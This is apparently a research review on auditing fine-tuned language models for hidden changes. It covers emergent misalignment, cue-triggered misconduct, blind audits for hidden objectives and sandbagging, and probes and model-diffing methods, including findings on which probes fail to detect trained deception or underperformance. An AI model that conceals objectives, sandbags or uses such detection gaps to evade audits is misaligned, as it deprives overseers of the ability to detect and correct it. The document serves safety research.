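Conversation restored less than half of the model's lost score on grammar and about a quarter on meaning. Practice on the same kind of question as the test raised both scores above those of the intact model. Wang and colleagues compare this with targeted therapy, but a model that goes from 57.4% to 98.9% has probably learned how these particular questions work. Judged by its score alone, it would seem better than the intact model, although its experts were still damaged.

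## Language models retrained to differ without losing their scores

Fine-tuning can change how an undamaged model behaves while hardly affecting its benchmark scores. When researchers make such a change deliberately, they know what it is, so they can count how often a test detects it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that the users had not asked for, and gave no warning. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned if it behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend.

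The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. The model answers each question many times, and a second language model grades the answers. Betley's team also trained two control models, one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control became broadly misaligned on this test, so the team suggested that the misalignment depended on the bad intent the code implied.

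How often the misconduct appears depends on the model and the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Betley's misaligned models also lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Tests of truthfulness can therefore detect part of the change.

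Tests of ability mostly do not. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared every result with the original model. They measured ability with three benchmarks, covering science questions, school maths and following instructions. They measured eight kinds of misconduct with 3,202 other items, leaving out any on the subject of the training data. For each kind, they calculated:

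shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for six of the models.

| Model | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) | Average shift in misconduct | Shift in deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
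| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Most of these models kept their ability scores, but several gave many more incoherent answers, which any reader would have noticed. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of a hidden change. Its ability and coherence stayed the same and most kinds of misconduct barely changed, but deception rose substantially. The original models already scored between 46% and 70% on deception, so the rise is smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.425 would raise a starting rate of 60% to 77%.

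Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but it may be no more resistant to change than the others, because the fine-tuning method adjusted only some of the parts that carry information between tokens in this model. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so a second run could give somewhat different figures.

The eight standard questions missed some of these changes. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, scores on these questions correlated strongly with the average shift in misconduct (0.84). But the eight models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on average, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Those fine-tuned on wrong maths answers also averaged zero, although deception had shifted by 0.31. A low score on the eight questions is reasonable evidence that little has changed overall, but weak evidence about any one kind of misconduct.

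### Changes that appear only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions and did as well on TruthfulQA as the original GPT-4o. The researchers then reworded the questions to mention the sea. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

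The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, so that the code made up a fifth of the training data. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to write its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the rate was less than 2.1% without the instruction and 31.2% with it. The instruction is harmless but resembles the training data.

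One of Betley's original controls also turned out to have a change that the standard questions missed. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions. When the researchers put the same questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the control still looks mostly valid for the model Betley's team first reported on.

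The evidence is weaker for models that had further training to repair them. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without it. Three trained copies each answered eight questions 100 times, so the difference is roughly ten misaligned answers against one.

These are out-of-range changes, like the lookup table that fails only on three-digit sums. The researchers found them because they knew the training data and could put its features into the questions. A tester without that knowledge would have to find the cue by chance, which can take too many trials to be practical if the cue is rare.

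Two other follow-ups suggest that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed one small set of patterns from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned also made it misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning and could predict from them how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to choose the most revealing questions in advance.

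### Blind audits

In the experiments above, the same people planted the change and tested for it. A blind audit gives those jobs to different people. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

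Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. One successful method used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label. Marks's project also introduced a behavioural technique in which the language model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. That message may contain information that the model has learned to leave out of the assistant's replies.

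Investigators did worse in a later audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a team of three or four people look for models trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. To win, the team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every model that was doing it and no more than 50% for any honest model, with clear evidence for each accusation. Access to the models' answers was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Ten methods failed to identify them reliably, including some that read activations and some that retrained the models. Sandbagging may be harder to find than a hidden objective because an honest but weaker model would also score low. The reward-exploiting model, in contrast, had dozens of odd habits that could reveal it.

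Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the people with an automated investigator, a language model that can question the target model and use extra tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama-3.3-70B, such as flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by two methods, either with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, again by two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

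The investigator audited each model 16 times with each tool. It ends each audit with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. The figure below for the best internal tool comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Type | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | behavioural | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text outside the chat format | behavioural | 58.0% |
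| Model writes the user's next message | behavioural | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that someone else began | behavioural | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | behavioural | 30.9% |
| Best tool that reads or alters activations | internal | 44% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | internal | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a wide variety of prompts written by another language model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools hindered the investigation by producing false leads. For example, models with activations altered to encourage honesty often output false confessions of faults.

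The success rates are generous, because an auditor with ten guesses would have to rule out at least nine false ones. They also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time when the models had learned the behaviour from documents. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points when the models had learned it from conversations and then had the more effective training against confessing.

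Which tool works best also depends on the behaviour. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The internal tools did not help to find this. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so nobody had to guess the cue. In one of the models sceptical about AI regulation, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. That rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with another internal tool, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

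Finding relevant evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

### Asking the model

An easier approach is to ask the model what has changed. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices without telling them that the choices were risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a model described itself as risk-seeking when asked how it decides between two lotteries. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly chosen amounts, and the models could report these weights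 accurately without seeing their own choices. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that training even the simplest kind of add-on is enough to make a model describe its new behaviour.

Self-reports can also track emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings moved back after corrective training. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code, which Betley's team used when they first produced emergent misalignment.

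Most attempts to get a model to describe a planted behaviour fail. Shenoy and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 model, and each described its planted behaviour less than 10% of the time. They also asked a copy of Marks's reward-exploiting model 100 questions, and its answers revealed only 2 of 52 trained habits. That model is a hard case because it had learned to conceal its objective, but auditors would most want to catch models like that.

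Shenoy and colleagues trained an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They made hundreds of models with known behaviours and trained one adapter to make each model describe its own behaviour correctly. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own figure for plain-text continuation is 58%, which would leave the adapter almost no advantage.

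With the adapter, the reward-exploiting model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 habits but never the objective behind them. The sandbagging models that the human investigators had failed to catch described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers with the adapter, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. Given so many false alarms, one such answer is weak evidence, and a useful verdict would require many answers and a comparison model.

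False alarms are a general problem with this method. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to a model with no planted behaviour, the adapter often reported behaviours from its own training examples. Split-brain patients also gave confident but false accounts of why they failed a task, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence in either case.

Models without planted behaviours do not describe themselves well either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average correlation between self-reports and measured behaviour across seven tests was 0.08. Asking how a typical language model would behave gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.14. So the self-reports seem to reflect general beliefs about language models more than a model's knowledge of itself.

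Training a model to predict its own behaviour improves its predictions, but the improvement might not come from introspection. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the results of experiments on their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The risk-seeking result is harder to explain without introspection, because nobody had given that model a description of its choices. Models may be able to report a simple, strongly trained disposition without being able to tell what caused a particular answer.

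### Planted and unplanned changes

These results matter for real audits only if planted changes resemble accidental ones, and some evidence suggests that planted changes are easier to find. Training a model on a single narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in its activations even during unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong there.

Behavioural tests can also miss a false belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models which had learned a false fact from invented documents struggled to identify it when asked only once. Asking about "surprising beliefs" often revealed it, but only because the documents had presented the fact as surprising. The same question is unlikely to reveal a false belief learned from ordinary text.

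Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations and had helped in audits of planted behaviours. They first collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors. They then used an automated predictor to judge whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than when it read the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

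The comparison with AuditBench is not quite fair, because predicting the effect of an edit and discovering a hidden habit are different tasks, and a tool could be good at only one of them. Still, the experiment shows that a behavioural probe can find the cause of unplanned behaviour, in this case by editing the prompt and asking again.

Planted changes also vary in how easily tools that examine a model's internals can detect them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to detect internally in some models than in others. Blending it into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how an accidental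 habit would arise, often made it harder to detect. An audit tool's success rate therefore depends as much on how the test models were made as on the tool.

Planting a change carelessly can also hide it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with planted quirks. A tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), but the 19 models share only three quirks, so they are not independent cases. In another collection, models with a planted decision rule had lost about 14% of their original score for chat quality. A tester who compared them with the original model in ordinary conversation might have noticed that something was wrong without being able to identify it.

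In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on unplanned changes. They took two open models and downloaded 213 versions that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. They gave each version and its original 1,523 harmful requests to see whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither on subjects such as fraud and weapons. Then they tried to predict the result without running the requests. The table gives the share of correct predictions for fine-tuned models that were not used to train the prediction methods.

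| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Activation classifier | 66.4% | 50.9% |
| Best introspection adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |

Asking the models was worse than guessing, perhaps because they gave much the same answer regardless of how they had changed. The trained methods did better, but always giving the most common answer is a strong baseline. On subjects that were also new to it, the best adapter was right 56.3% and 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for the constant answer. Accuracy alone understates the adapter's value, because a constant answer can never identify the models that moved in the less common direction. But at these rates, the adapter could at most help a developer decide which models to test first.

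### Which probes found which change

| Planted change | What missed it | What found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misconduct on many subjects after narrow training | Most ability benchmarks | Open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and separate tests for each kind of misconduct |
| Misconduct tied to a cue | The eight standard questions and, for the fish recipes, TruthfulQA | The same questions with a feature of the training data added |
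| Hidden habit learned from documents | Direct questions, in most cases | Continuing plain text, in over 80% of audits |
| Hidden habit learned from conversations, with the more effective training against confessing | Direct questions | No tool did much better than ordinary conversation |
| Special treatment of one group of users | Ordinary conversation, in most audits | Having the model write the user's messages |
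| Deliberate underperformance | Ten methods, behavioural and internal | An introspection adapter, weakly and with many false alarms |

Several of the successful probes recreated part of the training. Continuing plain text worked best on models trained on documents, and the coding instruction worked on models trained on code. Someone who can read the fine-tuning data can therefore design better probes than someone who has only the finished model. Reading the data helps less with side effects like those in the 213 downloaded models, because the data may have no obvious connection with what changed. Yoshida's team found those changes by giving each model and its original the same requests, which requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

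## Comparing the insides of two versions of a model

A developer who has kept the original model can compare both its answers and its insides with those of the new version. Judging whether the internal difference is large requires a measure, and the common measures often disagree. Some show a large difference even when the model's answers are unaffected, and some fail to detect changes that alter many answers.

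### Four changes to a tiny network

A network can add two inputs, each 0 or 1, using two units. Unit 1 copies the first input, unit 2 copies the second, and the output adds the two units' values. The network has six weights. The four on the connections into the units are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the two on the connections out of them are both 1.

Swapping the two units along with their connections, or doubling the value of unit 1 and halving its outgoing weight, would leave all four sums correct. A rotation would too. It replaces the units' values a and b with 0.71 × (a − b) and 0.71 × (a + b) and adjusts the outgoing weights to match. But cutting the connection from unit 2 to the output would make two of the four sums wrong.

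| Change | Sums still right | Weight distance | CKA | Old classifier right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the units | 4 of 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 4 |
| Double unit 1, halve its outgoing weight | 4 of 4 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 4 of 4 |
| Rotate the units' values | 4 of 4 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 3 of 4 |
| Cut one outgoing connection | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |

*Weight distance* is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching weights. Swapping the units changes four weights by 1 each, which gives √4 = 2. Setting every weight to zero, which would destroy the network, gives the same distance.

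*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to one another. For each network, researchers first subtract the average activations. Then, for every pair of inputs, they multiply the two sets of activations number by number and add up the results, which gives a table of similarities. Finally they compare the two tables:

CKA = sum of products of matching entries ÷ √(sum of squares in table 1 × sum of squares in table 2)

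A CKA of 1 means the tables match, apart from an overall scale. Swapping units or rotating the activations leaves a table unchanged, but rescaling one unit changes it.

The old classifier, which was fitted to the original network, predicts that the first input is 1 if unit 1's value is above 0.5. Swapping the units reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance, although the network still adds perfectly.

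Cutting the connection is the only change that causes wrong answers, yet it has the smallest weight distance. Neither CKA nor the classifier detects it, because both depend only on the units' values and the cut comes after the units.

### Weights and activations in real models

Language models allow the same harmless changes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, notes that units can often be swapped and that some kinds of layer can be rescaled if the next layer compensates. In many models, an engineer can also rotate the list of numbers that represents each token between layers, as some quantisation methods do.

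*Weight distance* is therefore nearly meaningless for two networks trained separately, unless someone first matches their units. It is more useful for a fine-tuned copy, which starts from the original's weights and usually stays close to them. But even a small change in weights can have a large effect, and people can rarely tell what a weight difference does by inspecting it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing such differences in words.

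Comparing activations avoids some of these problems, but similar activations do not guarantee similar behaviour, and similar behaviour does not guarantee similar activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The output of such a network depends only on the product of its two weight matrices. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by that matrix's inverse therefore changes the activations between them without changing the output. The researchers used this freedom to arrange a network's activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

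Conversely, two networks with identical activations can give different answers if their outgoing weights differ. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this pair of results a double dissociation between function and representation, and examines the question in nonlinear networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, in a family of models that includes language models, two models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have dissimilar activations.

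This freedom has limits in practice. Braun and colleagues found that the training data fully determine the similarity table of solutions with the smallest possible weights. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights also need activations that reflect the task, but tolerating noisy inputs does not require this. Two networks may therefore have similar activations because both have small weights or tolerate noise in their weights, not simply because they do the same task.

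A poor choice of measure can affect practical decisions. Karasan studied a tool that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved document contains the evidence for an answer. To decide how many patterns in the activations to use, the tool compares the activations with a copy in which it has shuffled each unit's values. Karasan rotated the activations of five models without changing what the models computed, and this changed a median of 26% of the tool's decisions. Repeating the shuffle without a rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Other scores that rotation cannot affect separated the documents about as well.

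Even a sound measure of internal change does not show which changes matter. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, located the components that drive performance on a task and compared their positions with the layers that fine-tuning had changed most. The two were largely unrelated, so a developer who inspected the most altered layers first could easily miss the components that drive performance.

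Another approach, called *stitching*, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination works. This tests whether the second network can use the first one's activations, but it can mislead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites networks that had learned to rely on different visual cues and could still be stitched together successfully.

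### What an activation classifier detects

Researchers usually score an activation classifier by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a dishonesty classifier gives two dishonest answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The dishonest answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

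After a swap or rotation, a classifier trained on the original model may fail, but a new one trained on the altered model would do as well as before. A new classifier's score therefore measures how easily a property can be read from the activations, even if the model never uses it.

A classifier may also depend on clues that are visible in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested activation classifiers ("probes") for sandbagging, flattery and bias. Some conversations revealed the behaviour, for example in the instructions to the model or in its written reasoning, and removing such text lowered the classifiers' performance. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the original evaluation. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. These comparisons change the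 model as well as the text, so missing clues may not explain the whole drop. But the sandbagging result is close to guessing, and reading these models' output would not help either.

Classifiers can also suggest that behaviour has changed more than the processing behind it. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to school maths problems. The share of problems the model solved at the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 94.5% at the start and 96.9% at the end, so it could already find nearly all the solutions before this training.

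The researchers then planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions the model had got right, and trained classifiers to detect the mistakes from its activations. For one type of mistake, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, a spread small enough to be due to chance. It varied just as little for the other two types. As a positive control, they trained a classifier to tell early versions from late ones. It reached 0.93 at the final answer and was near chance during the reasoning steps, so the method could detect a change where there was one.

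The result covers one small model, one kind of problem and a modest gain. The figures for 256 tries come from 128 problems, so the rise is about three more problems solved. The earliest version had already been trained for 200 steps, so the comparison would miss any earlier internal change. The study is better evidence that later training left the detection of mistakes unchanged than it is for the broader claim that reinforcement learning leaves reasoning unchanged.

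### Dictionaries of shared features

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one dictionary of features for both models, with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has a separate activation pattern in each model. If a feature's pattern is strong in the fine-tuned model and almost absent from the original, researchers may conclude that fine-tuning created the feature.

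*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the standard way of training a crosscoder wrongly labelled many features in a small Llama model as exclusive to the chat version. A method that fixes how many features may be active made far fewer such errors. But its dictionary accounted for only 81.5% of the variation in activations, so it could miss a change in the rest. More than one dictionary can also fit the same activations, and rescaling one model's activations can make shared features look stronger in that model unless researchers correct for it.

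In the blog post *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell used a crosscoder to argue that internal change does not predict a change in output. Blackwell reports fine-tuning Llama models for only 50 steps on four kinds of text. Internal change was measured by a "peak cross-reconstruction ratio", and output change by KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-weight model.

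| Training text | Internal change (peak ratio) | Output change (KL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| General instructions | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, and Blackwell concludes that in large models, more of one kind of change goes with less of the other. But with only four points, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, one time in three.

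The claim that advertising copy "barely" changed the outputs is also doubtful. The model trained on it had a KL divergence of 0.478, the lowest of the four, but Blackwell calls 0.49 "substantial" for a smaller model trained on Seneca. The internal measure is a peak value, so it may reflect one extreme point rather than the whole model. When Blackwell used CKA instead, the model trained on general instructions had the largest change in the late layers, although the crosscoder had ranked it lowest. This makes its large output change less surprising. The series is therefore better evidence that internal measures disagree than that the size of a model's internal change doesn't match the size of its output change.

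### One picture from two networks

Networks small enough to inspect completely provide a cleaner example. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour.

One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from random variations. The researchers trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights and using the usual method, to draw the same skull. The two pictures are effectively identical, so no test that used only the pixels would tell the networks apart. This is close to a pure route-only difference.

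Researchers can also draw each unit's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are disorderly, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation* because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, which also interfere with unrelated features.

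Changing one weight at a time makes the internal difference visible in the output. In the Picbreeder network, some single weights change the width of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight the researchers varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The difference remained when the researchers moved many weights at once in random directions. Because that test does not depend on how the units are viewed, it suggests that the disorder was not just an artefact of examining individual units, which can look disordered when a tidy arrangement is rotated.

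The comparison does not show that ordinary training always has this effect. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated networks over many generations, so the process favoured networks whose mutations gave sensible pictures. The extension to language models is mostly an analogy. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that GPT-3 did not use one general procedure for addition, but the evidence is behavioural and comes from six trials.

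### Shifts that leave the answer alone

Rewording a question changes the activations of a single model, and the size of the change again poorly predicts its effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six ways meant to preserve the task. When Qwen3-32B had answered the original question correctly, it got only 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8%) wrong. For Gemma 4 31B, it was 185 of 2,568 (7%).

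Whether a shift changes the answer depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose the right option leads by 2 points. A shift of 3 points directly against it changes the answer, while a shift of 5 points in a direction that affects all the options equally does not. In Qwen, the original lead alone predicted which rewrites would fail, with an AUROC of 0.869. Adding the size of the shift, and how much it grew between two layers, raised the AUROC to 0.953. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose those layers using the same collection of questions.

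To test whether the direction of a change in activations matters, Hu and colleagues took the difference between one attention component's activations for the original and reworded questions, and added it back while the model processed the reworded question. On a new set of questions, this restored the right answer in 13 of 27 failures. Random shifts of the same size restored it in none of 108 attempts.

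The effect depended on the exact layout of the question. In a further experiment with four orders of the answer options, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure did so in only one order. Internal measurements of a failure on one version of a question may therefore be of little use for understanding another version.

Stability across many rewordings is more informative. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far a model's activations for the same item moved as they varied the wording, format, context and language. Among items it had answered correctly in the original wording, Qwen2.5-7B got 83.8% of new variations right when the item's activations were stable and 66.3% when they were not. The model's score on the original questions could not have revealed this difference. But Hu's results suggest that the size of the original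 lead might have predicted much of it, without any measure of stability.

### The case for comparing insides

Tools for comparing models' internals have worked best on models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran such models and their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens and translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote about something else, it produced text like its training data.

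The researchers gave these results to an automated investigator, which could also ask both models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An investigator without the internal results identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace also affected the models' predictions. When Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the activations with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training text. The same replacement improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models tested, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting.

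Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts training text made the traces much fainter. With equal parts, the investigator on average no longer identified the subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. So the method may work better on changes that developers introduce for research than on those they make to released products.

A newer method gets better results using only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, including Minder and Dumas, 2026) compared the scores that the two models give to every possible next token in random web text, then counted which tokens most often had the largest gains. This revealed more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture of ordinary and training text tested, including two parts ordinary to one part training.

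*Diff Mining* uses the models' scores for possible words, not their insides, so it can detect changes that a reader of the answers would miss. If the probability of "cake" rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, the word will still almost never appear. The method needs access to the scores and to the original model, which outside testers often lack.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only the models' written answers. In one, a language model described the differences between two models' answers. In the other, a sparse autoencoder found features that were more common in one set of answers. The methods performed about equally well, but the study did not test outputs against internals, because the features came from a separate model that read the answers, not from the models being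 compared.

Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had become harmful, but only the first detected that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither found that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. That assumption never appeared in the collected answers, so no method limited to those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's insides might have revealed it.

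*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes looking for such cases by fine-tuning a harmless reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then searching for prompts where the activations still differ.

### Tools that did not improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal tools could help an automated predictor judge if a prompt edit would change unplanned behaviour, which is harder than finding a planted subject. In their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an edit counted as mattering if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change was 15 points or less.

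On 1,294 such judgements about Gemma-3-27B, adding an internal tool changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from three AI companies gave the same result. The output of the tool that describes activations in words contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

The researchers suggest that the same tools had helped with planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning leaves out-of-place concepts to look for. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

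Karvonen and colleagues examined the common defence that these tools suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which the tool that describes activations in words had supplied the explanation, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

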